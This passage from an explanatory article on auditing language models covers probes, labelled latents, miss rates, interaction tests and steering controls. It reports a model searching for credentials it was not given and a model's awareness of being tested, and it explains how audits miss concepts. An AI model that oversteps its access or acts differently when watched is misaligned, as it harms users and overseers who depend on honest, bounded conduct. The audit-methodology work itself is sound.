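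Probes do not always agree with other measures. When Anthropic measured whether Mythos 5 represented that it was being tested, scenarios based on real coding sessions scored about the same as genuine sessions on the probes, but markedly higher on written descriptions of the activations and on the model's own ratings. Anthropic says the methods may capture different aspects of the concept or may just be noisy.

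### What a sound audit would report

If an audit draws a conclusion about a combination of two concepts, its report should give results for inputs that contain both concepts, only the first, only the second, and neither. The sales alarm would need to be tested on all four kinds of conversation, including borderline cases and cases where flattery and sales pressure occur in unrelated parts of the text. The number of tests also matters. An alarm that catches all of 20 known cases could still have a true miss rate of 14%, because an alarm with that miss rate would catch all 20 about one time in twenty.

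Auditors should report how often a label is correct in each activation range, because labels often fit a latent's strongest activations and fail on weaker ones. They should also report how many real cases of the concept fall below the flagging threshold, including those where the latent is inactive. An audit that reviews only the top 1% of activations can estimate how often its flags are right, but not how many cases it missed.

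To check whether latents interact, auditors must change them separately and together. If removing either of two latents lowers the output by 1, but removing both lowers it by 5, testing them separately misses most of the joint effect. An important pair can interact this strongly even when the additivity residual is small across many random combinations. Even 30 latents form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Auditors cannot test every combination, so they should start with those that would be most harmful.

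Interventions should cover several strengths in both directions, because testing only one direction may miss part of what a latent represents. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic steered with a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a transcript where the model had searched for credentials it had not been given. Weakening the latent reduced the searching, as the label would suggest, because the model went about its task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model refused the task as unsafe. Anthropic thinks the latent represents both the risky action and disapproval of it.

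Auditors should also compare each intervention with a meaningless one of the same size. For this comparison, Anthropic used a direction computed from "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", and the experiment on professions used random latents. Auditors should repeat the tests on the version of the model that people will use, because Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents often changed during the later stages of training.

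Wu and Che treat a latent's label as a hypothesis until new examples, altered prompts and interventions support it. By their standard, a latent that is active on a prompt is evidence about the audited model only if it also contributes strongly to reconstructing that model's activations, matches the difference in behaviour under investigation, or responds to an intervention. An inactive label calls for at least as much caution. The auditor can accurately report only that they found no active latent with that label, along with the results of any other methods that could have detected the concept.
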